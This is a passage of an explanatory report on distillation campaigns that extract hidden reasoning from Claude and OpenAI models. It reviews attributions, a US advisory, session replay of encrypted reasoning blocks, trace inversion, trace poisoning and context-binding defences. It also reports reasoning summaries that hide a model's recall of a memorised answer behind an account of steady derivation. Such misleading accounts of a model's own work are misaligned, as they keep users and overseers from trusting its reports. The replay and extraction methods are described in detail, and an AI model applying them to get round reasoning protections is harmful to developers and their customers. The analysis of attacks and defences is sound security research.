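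Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. Anthropic did not release the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

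### The White House memorandum

The US government adopted the companies' account in April. On 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) reports that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation.

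In a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios wrote that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and "jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information". That information could include hidden reasoning, but it could equally be other protected material, such as a model's private instructions.

The memorandum commits the government to sharing intelligence about distillation with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold perpetrators accountable. According to The Next Web, it is a policy statement and imposes no sanctions. Sanctions would depend on the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which had cleared its House committee the day before. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains that the bill would also require official assessments of extraction attacks and a public list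 of those responsible.

### Campaigns against Claude from March to July

The largest figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. It attributes new campaigns to seven Chinese companies with high confidence, and gives totals for five:

| Company | Period counted | Exchanges | How the company sought reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Prompting Claude to write it in the reply |
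| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Session replay, and other means |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Session replay |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | An extraction pipeline aimed at Opus 4.8 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | No extraction described |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so a higher total does not necessarily mean a higher daily rate. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over its two weeks, more than three times Moonshot's average. At that rate, it would have reached its total from the February report in just over four hours.

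Alibaba ran the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has measured, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Its software added a fixed instruction to each request, making Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba converted the results into supervised fine-tuning data and, according to Anthropic, used them to help train three versions of its Qwen models.

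It is unclear how much of this text was hidden reasoning. Claude might have copied out a hidden trace, or it might have worked through the problem in the visible reply. Given Luo and colleagues' results, Alibaba could have obtained good training data either way, but it would have bypassed Anthropic's protection only if Claude had copied the hidden trace. The 151 million exchanges therefore may not all contain stolen traces.

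Moonshot forwarded some Kimi users' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers without telling them. It saved at least some of the exchanges, including the signature field that holds Claude's encrypted reasoning. It then submitted the signatures in new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into readable text. Anthropic calls these "cross-session replay attacks". It does not identify the Claude model that Moonshot used to decode the signatures.

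This arrangement had an advantage over inventing practice questions because customers supplied a constant stream of real tasks, and each forwarded task could yield both an answer to sell and a trace to train on. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic does not report how many replays Moonshot ran or how many traces it recovered from them.

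DeepSeek also combined forwarding with replay. It looked for customers using its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus.

Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers probably did not know that their data was going to an American company. Anthropic says one Moonshot user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person, and that requests forwarded by DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Replay adds a further risk, because any password Claude repeated in its reasoning could end up in Moonshot's or DeepSeek's training data.

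Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China, used 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days to collect reasoning from Opus 4.8. It also sent captured traces back to Claude to be cleaned up for training. Anthropic calls this "replaying" the traces, which here means resending readable text that Zhipu already had, with no decryption needed. Over those ten days, 770,609 exchanges passed through the program that cleaned the traces. One trace might need several exchanges, so this isn't a count of traces.

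An extraction campaign can succeed even if the developer blocks nearly every attempt, because the attacker can reuse whatever gets through. Anthropic describes an experiment in which an unnamed company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority. The company then used the few techniques that had worked in a larger campaign.

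The other three companies mainly collected ordinary answers, according to the report. Xiaomi sent its own users' conversations to Claude, saved the new replies, and used Claude to judge the quality of answers. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to Claude and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that the shell company exists to harvest the conversations. If resold transcripts included encrypted reasoning blocks, a buyer could have decoded the blocks before the August fixes, but Anthropic doesn't report that anyone did.

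### The July campaign against OpenAI

OpenAI reported a smaller operation that specifically targeted hidden reasoning. The activity began at low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users, an average of fewer than four each. After further investigation, OpenAI found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and it had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July, according to The Tribune.

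One of the operators' methods was session replay. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI called it novel. OpenAI's monitoring may not have detected it before, but Green had described moving blocks between sessions in May, and Panfilov and colleagues were testing their own version in early July.

Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI called the 16,000 requests "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. OpenAI also did not identify the models involved. Even if every request had produced a full trace of 12,000 tokens, the total would have been about 190 million tokens. That is enough to fine-tune a small student model, but far less than the few trillion tokens that Zhu Wenjia of ByteDance had in mind. The count covers only two days in July, so the campaign as a whole may have collected more.

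OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. It did not say how many of the 15,000 users were in that cluster, and it was unsure whether all the operators belonged to a single group. OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution, and told Johnson it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

In its report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of using the same technique on Claude during the same months, which makes the attribution more plausible. The support is limited, because the two accusing companies share information about such threats and may have relied on some of the same evidence.

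### The advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's knowledge, but they do not say the government ordered it.

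The advisory is mostly about distillation in general, but it lists extracting reasoning among the companies' advanced tactics. It says MiniMax distilled reasoning from American models in late 2025 to improve its M2 model, which goes further than Anthropic's February account of MiniMax. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning.

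The agencies conclude from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. Scale shows how much effort the companies put into collecting data, but not how much the data improved their models.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both models came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. Later versions of V3 might explain part of the list, but R1 cannot. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose reasoning OpenAI never hid. DeepSeek's list includes Claude 3.7, which returned its full thinking as plain text. A company could therefore have trained on the reasoning of some of these models without extracting anything hidden.

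The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded in the ten-day period went to Opus, and that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The only attempt on Fable it describes in detail was by Zhipu, which gave up and switched to models with weaker safeguards. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic left out. Even if they are right, the data may not have included hidden traces, since Panfilov and colleagues found in July that no other Claude model they tested could read Fable 5's blocks.

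The advisory recommends that developers watch for suspicious accounts, share information with one another, and subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security, these changes could include limiting the depth of reasoning or quietly sending requests to a weaker model. This could spoil a competitor's training data without revealing that the developer had noticed. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and, without a warning, wouldn't know to appeal.

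### Denials, and the test on Kimi K3

China rejected similar accusations in July as American "hegemonism", according to Bénin Web TV (2026), which also notes that no court has established the agencies' claims. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, and that Greg Brockman of OpenAI considered it "too early" at the time to judge whether Moonshot had copied his company's models. OpenAI's accusation two months later concerned attempts to extract reasoning, not the training of K3.

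Elon Musk, who runs the competing AI company xAI, responded to Anthropic's February report by accusing Anthropic itself of "stealing training data at a massive scale". Anthropic's use of copyrighted books may weaken its moral case, but it has no bearing on whether Moonshot copied Claude.

Panfilov and colleagues used reasoning traces they had recovered from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether other companies' models responded unusually to this reasoning. They mainly used prefilling, which means starting a model's reasoning with text from elsewhere and letting the model continue. If K3 had learned from Claude's traces, it might continue the opening of one as Claude would.

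The researchers used 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half in STEM subjects and half in other subjects. For each question, K3 received the first 1% of Opus's decoded reasoning, which was four words in one geometry problem. K3 then wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole visible answer on its own. The researchers compared that answer with the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer by counting the sequences of one to three words that appeared in both.

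They generated batches of up to 100 answers and kept the closest match from each batch, so the test measured whether K3 could produce a Claude-like answer and not how often it did. As a control, they ran the test on Inkling, another open-weight model. They also used openings from K3 and Inkling on each other. A higher score means more overlap with the answer of the model that supplied the opening:

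| Model tested | Source of the opening | STEM, without opening | STEM, with opening | Other subjects, without | Other subjects, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.160 | 0.305 | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.205 | 0.217 | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.337 | 0.359 | 0.263 | 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | 0.411 | 0.414 | 0.306 | 0.320 |

Opus's openings increased K3's overlap with Opus on 29 of the 30 questions. Inkling's overlap barely changed when it received the same openings, so the information in them alone cannot explain the effect. After correction for eight comparisons, only K3's two increases with Opus openings were statistically significant.

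K3 resembled Opus only when its reasoning started in Opus's words. Otherwise, it sounded less like Opus than Inkling did. K3 may have learned Claude's style during training, with later training covering it with another style. It may also just readily pick up the style of a strong opening. K3 did not move much towards Inkling's style, which counts against the second explanation, but its ordinary answers already overlapped heavily with Inkling's, so it may have had less room to shift.

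Two further tests gave similar results. Panfilov and colleagues measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text, and found that K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 predicted passages by Opus and Sol much better than Inkling or DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. Short openings from Opus also made the reasoning of K3 and GLM-5.2 more like Opus's, and an opening from Sol made K3's reasoning more like Sol's. Inkling and the older DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no comparable change. These results don't rule out DeepSeek's involvement in the replay campaign, because Anthropic counted DeepSeek's exchanges in July 2026, probably too late for them to have influenced either model.

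Panfilov and colleagues say that they "cannot causally establish distillation". They did the analysis after the developers had fixed the replay flaw, so they could use only the traces they already had, which were few and came mostly from benchmarks. The decoded traces may contain copying errors. The researchers also used K3 and Inkling through outside services whose settings they did not control.

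Even proof that K3 was trained on Claude's output would not show how Moonshot got it. Every customer can see Claude's answers, and developers have published thousands of sessions with coding agents. K3 could also have picked up some of its style from Claude 3.7's readable reasoning. Moonshot's training records could settle the question, but the researchers had only the finished model.

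## What reasoning summaries hide and what they give away

Even if a developer blocked every attempt to extract hidden reasoning, its customers would still receive answers and could usually request a reasoning summary. A competitor can train a student model on both. The summary is meant to tell users roughly how the model reached its answer without giving competitors the exact steps to imitate.

### What a summary leaves out

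The model that writes the summary is typically cheaper and less capable than the one that did the reasoning. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured summaries of reasoning by GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. The median summary was about 592 tokens long, and the typical trace was about 4.2 times as long as its summary.

In one of their examples, the task is to find the number $k$ that makes $k\vec a+\vec b$ parallel to $\vec a-3\vec b$, given $\vec a=(1,2)$ and $\vec b=(-3,2)$. The summary lists the planned steps (working out both vectors, setting up a proportion and solving it) but no intermediate results. A student model trained on such text would learn to announce a plan but would have no examples of carrying one out. The visible answer is more useful here because it gives both vectors, the equation and the solution, $k=-1/3$.

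### Rebuilding a trace from the answer

Zhang and colleagues' attack, trace inversion, fills in the missing reasoning with a model trained for that purpose. It has three stages.

First, the attacker needs examples of complete reasoning, which open-weight models supply freely. Zhang and colleagues took traces for 10,000 questions from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and had another model condense each trace into a summary in GPT-5.4 mini's style. They then trained an inversion model to do the reverse. It receives a question $x$, a summary $b$ and an answer $y$, and learns to write the trace $t$ that they came from, by minimising

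$$-\log p(t \mid x, b, y)$$

In the second stage, they asked GPT-5.4 mini 10,000 different questions and gave its summaries and answers to the inversion model, which wrote a long trace for each question. The invented trace for the vector problem restates the question, expresses uncertainty about what "same or opposite direction" means, and checks for other solutions. Finally, they trained a student model on the questions, each followed by its invented trace and GPT-5.4 mini's real answer.

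Inverted traces look more like fresh attempts at a problem than copies of the hidden reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used R1 as a target because its real traces are visible. When they trained an inversion model on a much weaker model's reasoning, its traces had a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.248 with R1's. Luo and colleagues found an overlap of 0.198 between independent traces for the same problem, which is not much lower, although the two studies used different questions. An inverted trace can still be good training material, but it can't reveal a password or a dangerous passage that appeared only in the hidden reasoning.

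The scores below are percentages, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. The "weak model" is a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that learned its reasoning from R1.

| Training material | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Inverted traces, without summaries (inverter trained on R1) | 71.8 | 41.6 | 27.7 |
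| Inverted traces, with summaries (inverter trained on R1) | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
| Inverted traces, with summaries (inverter trained on the weak model) | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 |

The student model scored 76.0% on MATH500 when trained on inverted traces and 68.4% when trained on answers alone. This headline comparison overstates the attack's benefit, because training on answers alone lowered the student's score from 71.2%. The gain from inverted traces over the untrained student is 4.8 points.

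Adding summaries directly to the answers cut the MATH500 score from 68.4% to 19.8%. Passing them through the inversion model raised scores modestly, from 71.8% to 76.0% on MATH500 and from 41.6% to 43.7% on JEEBench. A developer that switched summaries off would remove only these modest gains.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.4 mini. R1's own traces, which anyone can collect, did as well on JEEBench and better on LiveCodeBench. R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, so the attacker already had a teacher of the same quality. The last two rows are better evidence that answers and summaries leak reasoning ability. There the attacker's only source of reasoning was much weaker than the target, which is closer to the position of a competitor that wants to copy a leading model. Inversion beat that source by 10 points on MATH500 and 12 on JEEBench.

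The attack was cheap. The 10,000 requests to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28, and a student trained on 15,000 reached 80.8% on MATH500.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Zhang and colleagues did not follow distillation with reinforcement learning, but Javaheri and colleagues expect a real competitor would. To check that expectation, they trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Its average score on three maths benchmarks was 19.8% with distillation alone, 24.3% with reinforcement learning alone and 30.5% with distillation followed by reinforcement learning.

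The order matters because distillation can help in a way that ordinary accuracy barely registers. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose distillation raises $p$, the chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt, from zero to 1%. A test with one attempt per problem would barely detect the change, but the model now has a 72% chance of finding a solution in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning can then make the model produce that solution more often, so a defence that looks successful straight after distillation may have left the attacker with most of what they needed.

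Javaheri and colleagues tested summaries on this basis. Their attack is simpler than trace inversion because a small model with no special training expands each summary into a full solution. They began with an open-weight teacher so they could compare the expanded summaries with the real traces. Of the three benchmarks, GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and the other two are harder.

| What the student learned from | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
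|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces, before reinforcement learning | 33.4% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Expanded summaries, before reinforcement learning | 24.0% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| Full traces, after reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Expanded summaries, after reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full traces, after a second round of both | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
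| Expanded summaries, after a second round of both | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

After one round of reinforcement learning, the student trained on expanded summaries matched the one trained on full traces on the two harder benchmarks, which is the result the paper emphasises. On GSM8K, however, the summaries left the student worse off than no distillation. A second round fixed this, but by then the full traces led by about two points on the harder benchmarks. The full traces were therefore still more useful than the summaries, but by much less than a test before reinforcement learning would suggest.

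Two controls suggest that the useful information came from the summaries. When the expanding model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, the student gained nothing. Training on unexpanded summaries gave no lasting gain either.

The researchers then attacked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the Claude and GPT models, they also recovered full traces by session replay, through a Microsoft service that still had the flaw. After reinforcement learning, students trained on expanded summaries again performed about as well as students trained on full traces. The researchers could not make this comparison for Gemini because Google had already blocked the replay.

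These were easy conditions for the attacker. The median Sonnet 4.6 trace was only 175 tokens long, so there was little for its summary to omit. On hard problems, where a trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, a summary omits far more, and nobody has shown that a small model could reconstruct the missing parts. All the students had 3 billion parameters or fewer and were trained only on maths. For Qwen2.5 students, it made no difference to the final score whether they had been trained on full traces, expanded summaries or neither. But OpenAI's study, which used a far stronger teacher and long security tasks, found that exact traces kept an advantage after reinforcement learning.

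For short maths problems, the experiments support Javaheri and colleagues' view that an approximate trace is enough. Their view is still only a plausible prediction for the long traces that developers most want to protect.

### Altering the trace instead of hiding it

Another group of defences lets users read the reasoning but changes it so that a student model learns less from it. The idea goes back to *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), which describes how to poison a trace while the model is writing it.

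At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Antidistillation sampling uses a small stand-in for the attacker's student to estimate how much each token would harm a student that trained on it. If $p(x)$ is the usual probability of token $x$ and $h(x)$ the estimated harm, the model samples from

$$\tilde p(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda h(x)}$$

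With $\lambda=0$, nothing changes. As $\lambda$ grows, harmful tokens become more likely, though the model still tends to avoid those it would never normally write.

Altering the traces also makes the teacher less accurate. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) puts the trade-off at roughly a 40% loss of accuracy for the student and 20% for the teacher. Even that trade-off depends on an attacker who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back, as earlier tests assumed. The altered traces often repeat themselves, and deleting the repetition made the student significantly better, without extra requests or any knowledge of the defence.

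Libon and colleagues therefore want every such defence to come with a statement of how many requests its attacker can send, how many different questions they have, and which API features they can use. Without that, a company or regulator that relies on the defence cannot tell whether it would stop a more capable competitor.

Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at several strengths, followed by reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy on the same three benchmarks for two students, each with its own teacher.

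| Poisoning | Teacher's relative loss of accuracy | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after | Llama-3.2-3B, before | Llama-3.2-3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | n/a | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| None | 0% | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low | 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild | 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High | 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

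The paper presents the Qwen result as a failure of the defence, because low and mild poisoning hurt the student at first but reinforcement learning closed the gap. However, the student trained without distillation finished at 40.3%, almost level with the one distilled from clean traces. Distillation had hardly helped, so there was little for a defence to protect.

Clean traces did help the Llama student, by 3.6 points, and in that case the defence worked. Llama students trained on poisoned traces scored lower than the one that had no training on the teacher's traces. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the method can sometimes be effective, though they suspect that these students did worse simply because their teacher was worse. Their stronger objection is that few developers would make a product 10% less accurate to frustrate competitors.

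Later work has tried to reduce that drawback. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the trace after the model has finished reasoning, keeping its information but making it less useful for training student models. The defence worked against students of up to 32 billion parameters. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) limits how detectable the changes can be, because earlier methods leave visible signs in the text that could show an attacker what to remove.

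*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) identifies a problem with how researchers have scored these defences. A test that checks only a model's answers misses the harm to users when the answers stay correct but the reasoning becomes stilted or nearly useless to read. The paper proposes a small trained add-on to the model, with one setting for its strength, and evaluates it on the fluency of the reasoning as well as accuracy.

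None of this helps much against trace inversion, because an attacker can discard the altered reasoning and work from the answers alone, which have to stay correct for paying customers.

At least one developer has used a related trick in a product. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code showed that Anthropic's API could silently add fake tool definitions to a session's instructions. A competitor that trained a model on the transcripts would presumably teach it about tools that do not exist.

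### Judging requests in batches

Summaries and altered traces both protect one response at a time, and Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any such defence can work across all subjects. A mathematician who wants a proof and a competitor who wants training data may send the same request. Leaving steps out of the proof would harm both, and the mathematician could switch to another company's model. The trade-off is easier to accept in a narrow field such as cybersecurity, where Anthropic blocks answers from Claude Fable 5.

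One suggested approach, called batch-level defence, is to examine sets of related requests together. A provider can learn little about a sender from one request for a proof, but ten thousand requests in the same format, covering every topic in a competition syllabus, look much more like data collection. The same approach might catch competitors who use a model to grade their own model's answers, or attackers who send many slightly different prompts to find one that gets past the safeguards.

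Someone first has to recognise which requests belong together. In the July campaign against OpenAI, the average user sent fewer than four requests with the extraction pattern, so the batch was spread across accounts. Javaheri and colleagues believe developers currently find such patterns after the event. They call real-time detection an important problem for future work, but did not build or test a system for it.

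### Where summaries mislead honest users

Customers who want to know how a model reached its answer can see only a summary of its reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues compared some summaries with their decoded traces. They used problems from the 2025 AIME and kept only traces within 5% of the reported length, which left 18 from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model wrote down the answer before deriving it. In a problem about the shortest total distance from a point to the corners of a pentagon, Opus begins by noting that this is a known AIME problem and that the answer is 60. It then starts on the geometry, but breaks off several times to try to remember more of the published solution. The summary opens with the law of cosines and describes someone noticing patterns and working steadily towards a result. A reader would conclude that Opus had solved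 the problem, when it had at least partly remembered the solution. This matters to anyone using such problems to measure how well a model reasons.

Most of the summaries were more faithful than this one. By the researchers' count, 8 of the 9 also gave the answer first. But a small change in wording can still mislead. In a problem about two circles, the trace and the summary both open with the answer, 293. In the trace, the model then says it will verify this by computing, but in the summary it says it will set up coordinates. The calculation that follows is the same, but a reader of the summary can't tell that the model was checking an answer it already had.

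In another Opus trace, the model writes down a half-remembered value for an area with a question mark after it, then drops it and calculates the area properly. The summary states the abandoned value as a fact, then gives the correct one two sentences later. In one of Sol's traces, the model counts the ways of pairing twelve letters, simplifies a fraction, and ends with a few remarks about how to present the answer. The summary covers only those remarks and omits the mathematics.

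Panfilov and colleagues would expect these errors when a weaker model summarises a stronger one. The stronger model's writing may also be hard to summarise. Sol's trace for the letters problem is in clipped half-sentences, while its summary is in fluent and rather cheerful English. A decoded GPT-5 trace on an obscure chemistry topic is even harder to follow, with repeated words and missing grammar. Such text seemed more common in GPT models than in Claude or Gemini. The decoder may have introduced some of these faults, although the GPT-5 copy had the same number of tokens as the original.

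A fluent summary hides this from the user, who might trust the answer less after seeing the trace. The researchers had 33 traces from one maths competition and were looking for bad cases, so they can't say how often summaries mislead in ordinary use.

### The case for showing the full trace

Commercial interests aside, Panfilov and colleagues think users should be able to read unedited reasoning. At present, only a few safety researchers can compare what a model writes in private with what it does. Millions of users, many of them experts in the subject they are asking about, might notice problems that those researchers miss. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that developers consider ending encryption for models no longer at the frontier.

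Given the distillation results, that is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. Once open-weight models have caught up with an older proprietary model, its traces offer competitors little they can't get elsewhere. In Zhang and colleagues' test, R1's freely available reasoning was about as useful for training a student model as anything they could reconstruct from GPT-5.4 mini. The argument is much weaker for a new model that leads the field, especially if other models could learn skills such as finding security flaws from its traces.

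A developer would still have to screen older models' traces for dangerous material and limit the change to new requests. If it published the old keys instead, anyone could read the secrets in logs that are already public.

Publishing reasoning traces could also bring back the pressure to make them presentable. Waiting to publish until a model is old removes most of that pressure, because its training is over, but a developer that expects to publish the traces in two years might still start tidying them now.

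## Tying encrypted reasoning to its user, session and model

A developer can stop session replay in two ways. It can store every reasoning trace on its own server and give the client only a reference number. Or it can keep sending encrypted reasoning blocks but make each block valid only in its original context, a method called context binding. Panfilov and colleagues propose both defences. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied mainly on context binding for their newest models.

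### Keeping the trace on the server

With server-side storage, the client holds only a random identifier, so anyone who finds that identifier in a published log has no ciphertext to decode. The developer can also delete the trace, which it can't do once customers hold copies of an encrypted block.

Panfilov and colleagues write that this design "fundamentally precludes replay and extraction attacks". That is true only if the server also checks who is using an identifier, and in which conversation. If the server looked up any identifier for any caller, an attacker could insert an identifier into a conversation with a weaker model, with the same result as replaying a block. The check is easy because the server already stores the trace and can keep the account, conversation and model alongside it.

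According to the paper, storing traces on the server would require more storage and a much more complex API. Disk space is probably the smaller problem. At about four characters per token, a 12,000-token trace takes up 48 kilobytes, so a billion of them would need about 48 terabytes, which is modest for a large cloud company. But the server must also find the right trace quickly, in whichever data centre handles the next request, and delete it on time. Claude runs on other companies' clouds as well as Anthropic's own service, and customers can move many conversations between them because they hold the encrypted blocks themselves. If the traces were stored on servers instead, those platforms would have to share a database to allow this.

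Storing traces can also break a privacy commitment. OpenAI would have to change what it has promised Zero Data Retention customers to keep their traces.

That promise is no longer the default for some of the most capable models. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 require 30-day data retention unless Anthropic expressly agrees to waive it, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A commitment to store nothing is therefore a weak reason to leave these models' traces with the client. However, Anthropic would still have to build a system that can supply stored traces to live conversations, which is more demanding than keeping records for 30 days.

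Customers can also lose flexibility. In the OpenAI forum thread *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer describes a type of background job that worked only with storage switched on. OpenAI's API rejected requests for encrypted reasoning for stored responses, so the developer could not move a conversation to another project halfway through or resume it after 30 days.

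On 2 November 2026, Anthropic began testing "message threads", in which the server keeps the conversation and the client sends only new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. Anthropic presents threads as a way to make long conversations faster, not as a defence against extraction. The short lifetime limits how much the company has to store, but a customer who returns after the thread expires will presumably need to send the full history again.

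### Adding one restriction at a time

Context binding works through a block's associated data, which the server recomputes when the block comes back. Each item that the developer includes there stops a different kind of replay:

| Item added | Replay it stops | Replay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| User account | Decoding a block from a stranger's log, or planting a block in a stranger's session | Replaying blocks from one's own account |
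| Session | Moving one's own block into a new conversation | Rearranging or omitting blocks within a conversation |
| Previous block | Using a later block without the one before it | Replaying the whole conversation in order |
| Model | Giving a strong model's block to a weaker decoder | Persuading the original model to disclose its reasoning |

The account is the easiest item to add. Each request already identifies the caller's account, so the API only has to compare it with the one in the block, and it needs no database. The developer must decide what counts as one account. Anthropic uses the customer's organisation on its own API and the AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. It also links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation, so colleagues can share a session. A drawback of the account check is that researchers who continue a stranger's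 published run lose the original reasoning.

Binding blocks to accounts by adding account names does not give each customer a separate key. If the developer keeps the single global key that Cryptography Engineering inferred, anyone who steals it can still read every customer's blocks.

Tying an encrypted reasoning block to its session is harder because a stateless server keeps no list of sessions. The client has to send the session number, and an attacker who copies a block can copy the number with it. Panfilov and colleagues do not explain how the server would verify the number. The session number offers much more protection if the server also checks what came before the block.

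### The hash chain

To check what came before, Panfilov and colleagues propose a hash chain. A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. The server computes this fingerprint for block $n+1$ and puts it in the block's associated data:

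$$h_{n+1}=H(\text{user\_id}\parallel\text{session\_id}\parallel H(R_n\parallel\text{salt}_2)\parallel\text{salt}_1)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $\parallel$ joins two pieces of text end to end, and $R_n$ is the reasoning in the previous block. The user_id identifies the account and the session_id identifies the conversation. The two salts are extra values, normally random, mixed into the input so that an outsider can't confirm a guess at the reasoning by hashing it. The server needs the same salts again when the block returns.

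The taxi conversation produced block A with the flight lookup, block B with the taxi booking and block C with the written answer. Suppose it belongs to account 17 and session S1. Real fingerprints are much longer, but two invented characters are enough to show the check:

| Block | Account | Session | Previous reasoning | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | S1 | None | 4f |
| B | 17 | S1 | Reasoning in A | 91 |
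| C | 17 | S1 | Reasoning in B | c2 |

The account's owner now moves block C into a new session, S2, hoping that a weaker model will write out the block's contents. The server computes a fingerprint from account 17, session S2 and no previous reasoning, and gets 7d. The tag on block C depends on the fingerprint c2, so the check fails and the server returns an error.

Sending A and B along with C in another session does not help, because all three blocks belong to S1. If the owner copies the old session number but sends only C, the check still fails because the reasoning from B is missing. The server opens C only if it arrives under session number S1 and follows B, and it opens B only if B follows A.

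Panfilov and colleagues say that the chain also binds the user's turns, but $R_n$ in the formula covers only the reasoning. If the formula were implemented as written, an attacker could keep all three blocks in order and rewrite the readable messages around them, which is another way to set up a request for disclosure. A working system would need wider coverage, and elsewhere in the paper Panfilov and colleagues recommend that the authentication tag also cover the exact prompt and the preceding conversation.

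### Forks, summaries and model switches

Honest customers also change their conversations. Panfilov and colleagues warn that binding every block to the complete transcript would break three common practices: forking a conversation to try two approaches, compacting a long one, and moving to a cheaper model.

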